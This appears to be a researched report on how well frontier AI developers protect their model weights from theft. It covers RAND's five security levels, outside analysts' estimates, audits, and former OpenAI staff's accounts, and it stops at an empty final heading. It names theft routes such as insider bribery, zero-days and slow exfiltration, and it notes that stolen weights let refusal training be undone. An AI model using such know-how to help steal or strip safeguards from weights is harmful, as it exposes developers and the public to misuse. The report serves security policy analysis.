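# How Secure Are Frontier AI Developers' Model Weights? What Outside Assessments Show

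## What does it mean to say how secure a developer's model weights are?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces an answer by combining its weights with the user's text in a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights encode what the model can do, and they are stored as files, which run to terabytes for the biggest models. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company that made it.

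Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, mostly keep their model weights private. A customer of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on servers that the company owns or rents. (Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, after which there is nothing left to keep secret.) The companies say little publicly about how they protect those servers, so outsiders have to rely on partial evidence.

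### Why a copy is worth stealing

A thief who steals a frontier model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, or the layout of its network, but RAND considered this harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

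A stolen copy also escapes the developer's safeguards, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer can watch for misuse only in requests that pass through its own servers. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this with a little more training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on the know-how behind the models, compares the theft of weights with the theft of training methods. A stolen method helps only a thief who has the computers, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability".

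Nevo argued that how quickly a stolen model loses its value depends on what the thief wants. In a race between countries, a newer model makes an old one less valuable, although the theft may still save the thief years. If the worry is that someone will use the stolen model to do something terrible, a better model elsewhere a few months later doesn't reduce that danger.

Nobody can undo a theft of weights, because the thief's copy works as well as the original and new passwords or repaired software don't affect it. Meta's 2023 model Llama and the French company Mistral's model Miqu both leaked onto the open internet, and RAND counted at least the Llama leak as irreversible. These leaks show little about how secure closely guarded weights are, though. Nevo noted that Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked, and Mistral's chief executive blamed the Miqu leak on a customer's overenthusiastic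 employee.

### Secure against whom?

Nevo objected to the common question of whether weights are "secure" or "insecure" because no system is perfectly secure. Spending on security raises the resources that an attacker needs, so fewer people could succeed. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* therefore sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker that a system can probably stop.

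| Attacker class | Team | Time | Budget, up to | Security level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | $1 million | SL3: can likely thwart them |
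| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

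RAND hedges its definitions of the security levels. Some ordinary state operations would still succeed against a developer at SL4, and SL5 requires only a plausible claim of protection. An OC4 attacker has only ten times the budget of an OC3 attacker, but it also has a state's backing, including legal cover for its crimes and the means to intercept communications. RAND judged that the top cyber nations can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

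Most arguments about the companies concern SL2, SL3 and SL4. A developer at SL2 applies standard security practices thoroughly and everywhere. It keeps weights on servers rather than laptops, encrypts them, tracks copies, requires staff to log in with hardware security keys for sensitive work, and has outsiders test its defences. RAND does not include insiders in the threat SL2 is meant to protect against, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

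SL3 assumes that the attacker is already past the outer defences, either as an employee or through a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The developer reduces the number of people who can read the weights and makes them work through software that hinders copying. Nevo showed why the number matters with the example of a chief executive who has 50 employees and is 98% sure that each one won't leak the weights. If all 50 can read the weights in full, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. SL3 also calls for a programme to detect disloyal or compromised staff, and for two independent layers of defence.

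At SL4 the developer has to expect attacks from a foreign intelligence service. A state may hold dozens of zero-days at once, so RAND asked for four layers of defence rather than two. At the most critical points, the developer relies on specialised equipment instead of trusting software or general-purpose hardware, for instance to cap how fast data can leave the system. These measures make work considerably slower and less convenient for staff. *The AI Security Landscape*, a later talk by Lahav and Nevo, who co-wrote the report, offered policymakers the shorthand that SL3 broadly means secure against non-state attackers but not against states.

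SL5 calls for eight layers of security and keeps the weights completely isolated from outside networks except when the model is in production use. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

### How RAND built the scale

The researchers, working with the security company Pattern Labs, interviewed 32 experts. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, and two studied insider threats. Four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier organisations. The other fourteen were senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The scale therefore rests partly on unpublished knowledge and partly on the views of people whose employers it would later be used to assess.

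The team compiled 38 attack routes from the interviews and the published literature, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, break-ins and bribery. The team included a route if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several experts vouched for secret cases of its use, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

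Experts then helped to score how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route, from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). Bribery, for example, scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Defences against a route generally entered the scale at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1, so defences against bribery belong at SL3. The team then adjusted the lists over several rounds of comment.

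These percentages describe a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences. "Success" means a useful step towards the weights, which may fall well short of getting them, so the percentages are not the odds that a given state will steal a given frontier model. They are also only roughly the middle of expert opinion in 2024. RAND said the nature of several routes, including attacks specific to AI and tricking employees, could change very rapidly.

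The scale's lower levels deserve more trust than its upper ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the evidence clearly rules out the idea that standard industry practice can stop the most capable states. He thought the opposite view was slightly overstated, because states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted.

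The disagreement follows from how much is known about each kind of attack. Defenders see tens of thousands of low-level attacks every year. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A judgement that a company has reached SL2 therefore draws on a good deal of experience, much more than a judgement about SL4 does.

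### Outcomes, checklists and promises

Each level describes an outcome in which a certain class of attacker will probably fail to steal the weights. The report also lists measures that might produce that outcome, 167 of them by Lahav and Nevo's count. RAND warned against treating this list as the definition of a level, calling its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". One reason is that an attacker needs only one way in, so a developer with excellent controls could still lose its weights through an extra copy with weaker protection. Another is that a developer might reach the same outcome with different measures.

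The lists work better for finding fault than for giving a clean bill of health. If a company consistently falls short of the SL3 list, there is good reason to doubt that it is at SL3, but a full set of ticks does not settle the matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept to this reading in 2026, describing their extension of the framework as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". (They also renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to set them apart from a parallel scale for know-how.)

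A sentence such as "this company's weights are secure" can mean at least four things. Take the hardware login keys that appear at SL2:

- **Posture** is the protection in place today. Perhaps every engineer uses a key and some contractors do not.
- **A promise** is what the company has undertaken to do, often in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to how dangerous its models are. It may promise keys for everyone before its next model.
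- **Compliance** means that somebody has compared the company with a list and found the item there. Depending on how hard they looked, they may have checked every account or only read the written policy.
- **Resistance** is whether an attacker of a stated class, trying in earnest, would fail to get the weights. The keys may have no bearing on it if the attacker bribes an administrator.

A company can fully keep a modest security promise and still have weights that are easy to steal. It can also pass an inspection and then change its systems, so the result may no longer apply. RAND's levels are claims about resistance to attack, which is the hardest of the four to establish. Companies that use the word "level" for their own security tiers do not necessarily mean the same thing.

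The most direct evidence of resistance comes from people who try to break in with permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) drew this lesson from penetration testing, in which authorised hackers look for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together instead of working down a list. The result holds only for attackers about as good as the testers. If ten professionals try for three months and fail to reach the weights, that is some evidence of security against OC3 attackers, but very little evidence of security against a thousand people with a billion dollars.

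### What outsiders can observe

Company statements about weight security are based on inside knowledge, but companies have an interest in looking secure, and independent assessors usually lack the access to check what they say. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments of frontier AI rely on public information and public products. The public material on weight security is mostly companies' promises and descriptions of their own security. Safety ratings based on it measure what a company discloses as much as what it does. Analysts who place companies on RAND's scale use the same public information, along with expert judgement and sometimes private conversations.

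Former employees have seen the controls at work, but only in their own part of the company and only until they left. Leaders know more about the company as a whole but have more reason to make its security sound better than it is, so an admission of weakness from them is usually stronger evidence than a reassurance. Government inquiries may be able to draw on classified information about what foreign intelligence services can do, which matters most at the top of the scale, where the least information is public.

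Of these sources, only disclosed incidents show real attacks. A breach proves that a weakness existed on a certain date and that a certain kind of attacker could exploit it. A lack of disclosed breaches is much weaker evidence of security because, as RAND noted, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

A security audit, in which an outside party examines internal systems and records, comes closest to observing a developer's security posture directly. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accepts that third-party assessments can build confidence in safety claims but says they "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further, and they distinguish four levels of assurance based on how much the auditor must take on trust. They think the best current practice in AI reaches the lowest level.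 An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

They also found that assessments at the end of 2025 were one-off and mostly covered models, seldom the organisations that hold them. An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

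## At what level do outside analysts place the leading developers?

Several outside analysts have placed the leading AI companies on RAND's scale, mostly between SL2 and SL3. None describes having examined a company's systems. The estimates are usually a sentence or two in a talk or essay about something else, such as how to reach SL5, and the analysts give little of their evidence.

Jeffrey Ladish gave the earliest estimate in a February 2024 talk, later published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). Ladish heads Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, and worked on security at Anthropic until 2022. Romeo Dean's estimate appeared in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop through 2027. A month later, Lisa Thiergart gave another in a talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025).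 She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group from AI companies, government and the security field that wants to make SL5 possible for American developers. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* explains the group's plans. The newsletter Attack Surface AI published the newest estimate in about May 2026, in *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026).

| Author | Date | Companies | Level | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
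| Ladish | February 2024 | "Most labs" | Between SL2 and SL3 | An "informed guess" |
| Dean | April 2025, describing December 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | SL2 | Inference from the number of staff assumed to work with weights |
| Dean | April 2025, describing December 2024 | Google | Possibly SL3 | Google is a more established company |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Most frontier developers | Finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; a few perhaps starting on SL4, some much lower | Her own "estimation" |
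| SL5 Task Force | Undated | Frontier developers in general | Below SL5; no level given | None stated |
| Attack Surface AI | About May 2026 | Frontier developers in general | "Broadly equivalent" to SL3 | None stated |

No analyst in the table places the typical developer at SL4. If any of these estimates is right, a foreign intelligence service that made a serious attempt would have a good chance of getting the weights. The analysts disagree about whether the companies could stop criminals and their own staff.

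### Inside contact and inference

Ladish guessed that most labs were fairly secure against opportunistic attackers, not fully secure against well-resourced criminals, and not secure against even moderately resourced attacks by states. He gave Lapsus$, a group with many teenage members, as an example of an attacker that SL3 should stop. In 2022 Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker Nvidia and took source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. The group got in by tricking people and needed no zero-days. Ladish also expected that a state had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from an AI company, but he offered no evidence of a theft.

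Ladish's inside knowledge of Anthropic was old by February 2024. When he worked there, the security team consisted of him and one colleague, both part-time. It had since grown to a few dozen people and was about to double, and he noted that he was describing the company as an outsider. He had talked to the RAND researchers but stressed that he did not speak for them. In the automatically generated summary on the talk's web page, his guess appears as a flat statement that most labs "are only at Security Level 2-3".

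Before giving her estimate, Thiergart pointed out that nobody states these levels publicly. She was in regular contact with the industry through the task force, which then had about 40 members. Later in the talk she based some figures about the companies' staff on her dealings with them, but she did not say whether the security estimate came from the same dealings. She also said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, a practice she expected the companies to scale back. This is hard to reconcile with her estimate, because RAND's list for SL2 has developers store weights only on servers. Any company where the practice continued in May 2025 had not yet finished SL2.

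On its page, the SL5 Task Force itself claims only that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, a level that RAND had already called unattainable in 2024. The group plans to work out the gap between today's security and SL5. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, and they may well know more precisely where the companies stand than the page indicates.

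The footnote to the newsletter's estimate only repeats RAND's definition of SL3. Another footnote in *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits Anthropic with two measures that resemble SL4 requirements, based on the company's own February 2026 risk report. One allows machines to run only approved programs. The other limits how fast data can leave the network, although RAND wanted hardware to enforce that limit and Anthropic enforces it at the network level. The essay also cites a run of lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026 as proof of "a low baseline security posture". That description fits poorly with the estimate that the sector can hold off ten professional criminals for months.

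Ladish and Thiergart therefore had some contact with people inside the companies, while Dean and the newsletter seem to have worked mainly from public information and general reasoning. This contact gives the first two estimates only a little more weight, because neither speaker described what they had seen or heard. The field is also small enough that the four may have influenced one another.

### What RAND has said

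These numbers use a scale RAND published in 2024, but they are not RAND's findings. RAND rated no company in that report and called deciding which real systems meet which level "a challenging and even controversial task".

The report does contain general remarks about the sector. RAND named eight measures that frontier developers should treat as urgent and wrote that the companies had not yet comprehensively implemented them. Five of the eight belong to the SL3 list:

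- fewer people with access to the weights
- interfaces that make copying harder
- a programme against insider threats
- several layers of defence
- advanced testing by an outside red team

It seems to follow that the typical developer fell short of SL3 in mid-2024. But RAND did not draw that conclusion, and the phrase "not yet comprehensively" could describe a company that had done most of the work. Many of RAND's experts also believed that organisations of all kinds already had many of the lower-level measures in place. Together, these remarks are consistent with SL2 or a little above, but they are too general to count as an estimate.

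Nevo was blunter in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, where he called the machine-learning infrastructure used across the industry "shockingly insecure". Hardly anyone audits the firmware (built-in software) of AI chips. Training software draws in huge amounts of other people's code, and some key tools come with a warning that they are not meant for secure environments. A developer that uses these tools takes on their weaknesses, but how exposed its weights are depends on what it has built around those tools.

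RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It uses the security levels as a reference point and concentrates on which controls the companies found hardest to implement and where the government could help. It concludes that security was probably uneven across the sector, which is again an inference from what companies publish. The conclusion rests mainly on how much the companies' policies differed and on some companies' doubts that their models needed strong protection.

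RAND's most favourable remark came in 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that the measures at the lower levels of their scale for know-how match good industry practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". They cite Dean's forecast in a footnote as an example of attempts to quantify the damage from stolen know-how, but they do not endorse Dean's ratings.

### How Dean arrives at level 2

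Dean's is the only estimate in the table with an argument that a reader can follow and dispute. It begins by tightening the scale. RAND's SL3 describes a system that "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, with no number attached to "likely". Dean requires a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. (Dean's labels, WSL1 to WSL5, are the same ones that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use for RAND's original levels.)

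A 95% chance of stopping a single attack is a demanding standard, but it is less reassuring over many attacks. If attempts are independent, a company that meets this standard has about a 60% chance of stopping ten in a row.

The two-month limit matters because large files take time to copy. Dean's appendix puts a December 2024 model at one terabyte, which a thief could copy in two months at half a terabyte a month. That is about 1.5 megabits per second, slower than most home internet connections. As models grow, a thief has to copy faster to meet the limit and is easier to notice. The appendix's figures are rough, though. Another table gives two terabytes for the same date, and the figures for December 2025, four terabytes at one terabyte a month, imply four months of copying. None of this changes the level 2 rating, which Dean bases on people.

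Level 3 is the first level that requires a company to withstand its own insiders. Dean describes OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups whose security efforts, though noteworthy, were still at an early stage in December 2024. Dean also assumes that around 1,000 employees at a company like these can interact with model weights in their daily research, and so did not expect either company to stop a disloyal employee reliably enough for level 3, which leaves both at level 2 however well they keep out hackers.

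Extending Nevo's calculation about a chief executive with 50 trusted employees shows how strict this test is. If any of the 1,000 people could take the weights, and each decides independently whether to do so, each person's chance of leaking them must be no more than about 1 in 20,000 for there to be a 95% chance that nobody does.

The calculation depends on all 1,000 being able to take the weights, which is the weakest part of Dean's case. SL3 calls for restricted interfaces that let employees work with a model without being able to copy the file. Some of RAND's experts insisted that companies cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. If OpenAI and Anthropic had already moved most of their researchers to restricted interfaces, far fewer than 1,000 people could have stolen the weights, and the main reason for level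 2 would no longer hold.

Dean gives no source for the figure. It appears again in the forecast as the number of employees at the leading American company who have access to its recent research secrets. Those employees are not necessarily the people who can read its weight files, and there is no obvious reason for the two groups to be the same size.

Dean also thinks the companies' defences probably rely on products such as Nvidia's confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it. It is unclear why this would keep them at level 2. RAND placed confidential computing at SL4 and expected it to be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 considered it not yet ready for production use. Dean may be concerned that the companies were depending on immature technology.

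The case for Google is a single sentence: "more established tech companies" like it might be at level 3. Age and size are some evidence of a mature security department, but Lapsus$ also stole source code from Microsoft, which is at least as established. Thiergart, who said that most people look to Google as a leader in security, pointed out that one of its engineers had taken more than 500 documents on chip design. Documents and source code are much smaller than frontier weights and harder to contain, so neither case shows that Google's weights were exposed. Still, a company at level 3 should be able to stop both kinds of attack.

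Dean's appendix gives decimal scores for "OpenBrain", an invented company that represents the leading American developer: 2.2 in December 2024, 2.7 in December 2025 and 3.3 in December 2026. Dean rounds down to whole levels, so even 2.7 counts as level 2. In the forecast, American companies had little incentive to improve security in 2025, because the Chinese company DeepSeek was publishing models close to the frontier and the American companies still gained more from giving staff broad access. Dean expected that in 2026, models that noticeably speed up AI research would give the companies a reason to restrict the fast connections out of their data centres. Dean calls restricting these connections the main challenge in reaching level 3.

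### What the security professionals were asked

Dean drew on anonymous polls of security professionals for several forecasts. The first poll took place on 16 November 2024 at a workshop in Berkeley, where 27 of 30 participants responded to three statements.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
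| No AI company will reach SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion, it would take less than six months to bring a whole frontier development effort to SL5 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

None of the statements is about the level any company had reached. Dean takes the first result as a sign that security was "far from protecting against a state-actor threat". The participants probably did believe that, but their answers are consistent with SL2, SL3 or even SL4, since some state operations succeed at SL4 too. The statement also covers five years and every American developer, so a single theft from the weakest company would make it true. People who attend a workshop on AI security are likely to be more worried about it than most.

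The second poll, a smaller online session on 23 January 2025, collected estimates from ten people. The group put the chance at 51% that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project chose its staff to avoid this. If each researcher carries an equal and independent risk, that risk is about 0.36%. Among 1,000 people with the same risk, the chance of at least one spy or coerced person would be 97%.

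This supports Dean's view that large numbers are dangerous. But foreign agents are mostly part of the threat considered at SL4 and SL5, while the dispute about OpenAI and Anthropic concerns SL3, where the insider may be an angry employee or someone bribed by a criminal.

Participants in the second poll also gave a 41.5% chance that the planned Stargate computing cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate to suit the scenario, in which AI advances quickly and the government steps in. The polls therefore helped shape the forecast for 2027, but the level 2 rating for December 2024 rests on Dean's own reasoning about staff access.

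### One company at two levels

Much of the disagreement over whether developers are at SL2 or SL3 could arise even if everyone had the same facts. A hypothetical company trying to reach SL3 has put in place 36 of the about 40 measures that RAND's overview of that level adds to those for SL1 and SL2. It searches its data centres for intruders, monitors its systems for unusual behaviour and pays an elite outside team to attack it. But it lacks the three measures on restricted interfaces and the one on strict access rules, so 800 researchers can open the weight files directly.

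One assessor counts controls, finds 90% of the SL3 list and puts the company at SL3.

Another assessor judges the company by the easiest way to steal its weights. A criminal group with $1 million can bribe a researcher instead of attacking the data centre, so this assessor can't give the company SL3. The assessor can still give it SL2, because the threat at that level excludes insiders.

If 800 researchers have direct access to the weights and each is 99.9% certain not to leak them over a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 55%, ignoring the chance that monitoring would catch a thief. If the company limits direct access to 20 people and gives everyone else a restricted interface, the chance falls to about 2%. That change alone raises the company from SL2 to SL3 for the assessor who looks for the easiest way in. The assessor who counts controls had already placed it at SL3, with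 this control the only one missing from the list.

Dean clearly judges security by the weakest route, and Ladish comes close to doing the same, since he described his estimate in terms of which attackers would succeed. Thiergart's remark that some very advanced companies may be "starting to be doing some SL4" and the newsletter's footnote about Anthropic sound more like tallies of measures in progress. A company can adopt several SL4 measures and still have a gap at SL3. RAND generally advised developers to finish one level before spending money on the next, but accepted that a company in a hurry might have to start early on measures that take years.

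### Why the later estimates are higher

The estimates rise by about half a level in the little over two years between Ladish's talk and the newsletter's essay. Dean forecast a faster rise from a lower starting point, at half a level or more each year. A straight line between Dean's decimal scores gives about 2.4 for May 2025, not far from Thiergart's estimate, and just under 3 for May 2026, when the newsletter put the companies at SL3. Dean's scores and the newsletter's are not directly comparable, because Dean was scoring an invented market leader and the newsletter was describing frontier companies in general.

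The estimates may not cover the same companies. "Most labs" could mean three companies or ten, and Thiergart saw a wide spread, from developers that might be starting on SL4 to others far below SL2. An analyst thinking of the leaders will give a higher estimate than one thinking of the whole field. Dean and the analyst Zach Stein-Perlman do name companies. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2.

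The analysts also define the levels differently. Ladish was working from RAND's ten-page interim report, before the full version with its detailed lists was published. He described SL4 as protection against weaker states, or against a top state that ranks the company 400th among its targets, which is an easier test than RAND's "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". Dean later set the threshold at 95%, and the newsletter's standard was only broad equivalence. A company's rating could therefore have risen from level 2 to level 3 between 2024 and 2026 without any security improvements, because a more lenient analyst was rating it.

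Security has probably still improved somewhat. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members to several dozen people in two years, and the company says it had adopted measures toward SL4 by early 2026. Ladish thought ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to bring companies to SL3, and a few to SL4. But most of the specific evidence concerns one developer, and there is too little of it to show how much of the half-level improvement is real.

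Attackers have also improved, so the same defences now provide less protection. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it shrank from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A developer that barely met SL3 in 2024 and then left its defences unchanged would probably have fallen below SL3 by 2026, even though it would still have every protection RAND listed for that level in 2024.

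## What have former employees said about security inside the companies?

The analysts who place companies on RAND's scale mostly judge from outside. Former employees have worked with the companies' internal systems, but few have spoken publicly about how easily someone could steal the weights. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most specific account in 2024, when he told the US Senate that he and hundreds of colleagues could have stolen the company's best models. The best-known account is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned OpenAI's board about security and later lost his job there. Both worked on the same team and had left OpenAI by the end of April 2024.

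### What Saunders told the Senate

William Saunders was a member of technical staff at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. His team, first called alignment and later superalignment, looked for ways to understand and control AI systems. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he described "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities "would have allowed me or hundreds of other engineers" to get around access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He repeated the claim under oath at the hearing on 17 September 2024, saying "employees" instead of "engineers".

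Saunders mentioned GPT-4, and OpenAI reportedly finished the main part of that model's training in 2022, so some of the vulnerabilities must have existed between then and February 2024. He did not say what they were, how long each one lasted, whether OpenAI had fixed them or how he knew about them. He may have come across them in his own work or heard about them from colleagues.

Saunders's claim is about insiders, so it bears on whether OpenAI was at SL3. He was describing people who could get past the controls without permission, whereas the 1,000 employees in Dean's argument had permission to work with weights. A checklist assessment would have credited OpenAI with having access controls even if insiders could bypass them.

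Flaws like these also help outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an engineer's account can usually do whatever that engineer can do. Suppose 300 engineers could reach the weights, and each had a 0.5% chance of losing an account to an attacker in a given year. Attackers would then have about a 78% chance of getting at least one account that year. They would still have to copy a very large file out of the company unnoticed, and Saunders did not say whether OpenAI's monitoring would have caught them.

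OpenAI does not appear to have answered this claim publicly. Saunders expected the company to say it was improving, but he told the senators that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

Saunders also explained why he thought the problem persisted. In the questions and answers from the hearing, which Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript*, he said that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", so the company was reluctant to adopt a more secure system if it meant extra work for researchers or slowed them down. As a researcher, he was well placed to observe this, since he would have been one of the people doing the extra work. The restricted interfaces on RAND's SL3 list would create the same kind of extra work and delays.

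### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined the superalignment team in 2023, when it was new, and stayed until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He gave his account two months later in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, who introduced him as a friend (Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*).

By his account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 that called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets (the know-how behind the models). He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of OpenAI's leaders, who mostly said it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. The board pressed management about security, and management let him know it was very unhappy with him. Human resources then gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him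 it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

Before OpenAI fired him, a company lawyer interviewed him about his views on AI progress and the right level of security, and asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI also searched his digital records and found that he had shared a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers. It told staff that it had fired him for leaking.

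Aschenbrenner replied that OpenAI employees often asked outsiders for feedback in this way, and that he had removed a sensitive reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was no secret, because OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team. He said the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him because it had already warned him over the memo.

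OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about this version of events (*OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*). In July 2024 a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that the company appreciated the former employee's concerns and that raising them "did not lead to his separation" (reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). CryptoSlate quoted more of her statement, in which OpenAI disputed "his characterizations of our security, notably this incident". She said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

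That statement refers to the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging. Aschenbrenner described an incident that happened a few weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee, so either he meant a different event or one side has the dates wrong. A footnote to Patel's transcript says only that a link previously included there pointed to the wrong incident. It is therefore unclear which incident led Aschenbrenner to go to the board.

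Both sides agree that he raised security concerns with the board, that he shared a document outside the company, and that OpenAI cited the document when it fired him. They disagree about how much his security memo contributed to the firing. OpenAI's reason for firing him wouldn't establish whether the memo was right about security. The dispute matters more for what other employees may have learned from it about the risks of going to the board.

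Aschenbrenner has not publicly described a specific security flaw comparable to those in Saunders's testimony, and OpenAI did not say in its reply which of Aschenbrenner's criticisms were mistaken.

### The security chapter of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he argued that AGI might arrive within a few years and that the American government would have to take charge of protecting it. In the chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", he wrote that security at AI companies was not much better than "random startup security" and that the companies could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", amateurs who use other people's hacking tools.

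Taken literally, Aschenbrenner's phrase would mean the companies were struggling to reach even SL1. Four months earlier, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish had guessed that most of them were fairly secure against opportunistic attackers. Aschenbrenner was writing to alarm his readers, so treating his phrase as a measurement would be a mistake.

Most of the chapter's specific criticism is about know-how, which worried Aschenbrenner more than weights did. He said thousands of people across the companies had this knowledge and discussed it at parties in San Francisco. Papers on office walls and loose talk can reveal a training method, but a terabyte of weights can't leak that way. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the training methods behind them, and that weight security would become critical once AI reached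 AGI.

The evidence for his claims varies a great deal:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Commercial interests win whenever security requires a hard choice | Partly his own dealings with OpenAI's leaders, which he also described to Patel |
| Google DeepMind was at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4 | Google DeepMind's published safety framework |
| ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried to recruit almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper | Friends |
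| Even after a private crash programme, China could probably steal AGI weights if this were its top priority | An unnamed security expert |
| China downloads all American AI research and code every night | The investor Marc Andreessen, who called it "my own assumption" |

Only the first of these draws on what Aschenbrenner saw at work, and it concerns only OpenAI. He told Patel that the company's leaders would call security their top priority, then decline to spend serious resources on it or accept the trade-offs that basic measures required. This agrees closely with what Saunders said about research velocity.

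For *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*, Goldman (2025) interviewed more than a dozen of Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, as well as investors and industry insiders. An AI governance expert told her that Aschenbrenner's essay had repackaged "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". This suggests many insiders shared his general outlook, but the expert was describing the essay as a whole and did not vouch for its claims about security.

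Aschenbrenner also had reasons to make his case strongly. He was in a public dispute with OpenAI, which had fired him, and he launched an AGI-focused investment fund at the same time as the essay. The fund had grown to more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Some former colleagues suspected that he had prepared it while still at OpenAI. But these motives apply mainly to the essay. He wrote the memo in 2023, before he was fired and before the fund was public, and he received a warning for sending it to the board.

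Goldman also reported an allegation that Aschenbrenner, at a holiday party, openly told the head of another AI company how many chips OpenAI had. Two people said they overheard him, but he and the company head both denied through spokespeople that it happened. If true, the story makes Aschenbrenner look careless, but it also supports his complaint that people at AI companies talked too freely.

### Later accounts, mostly without names

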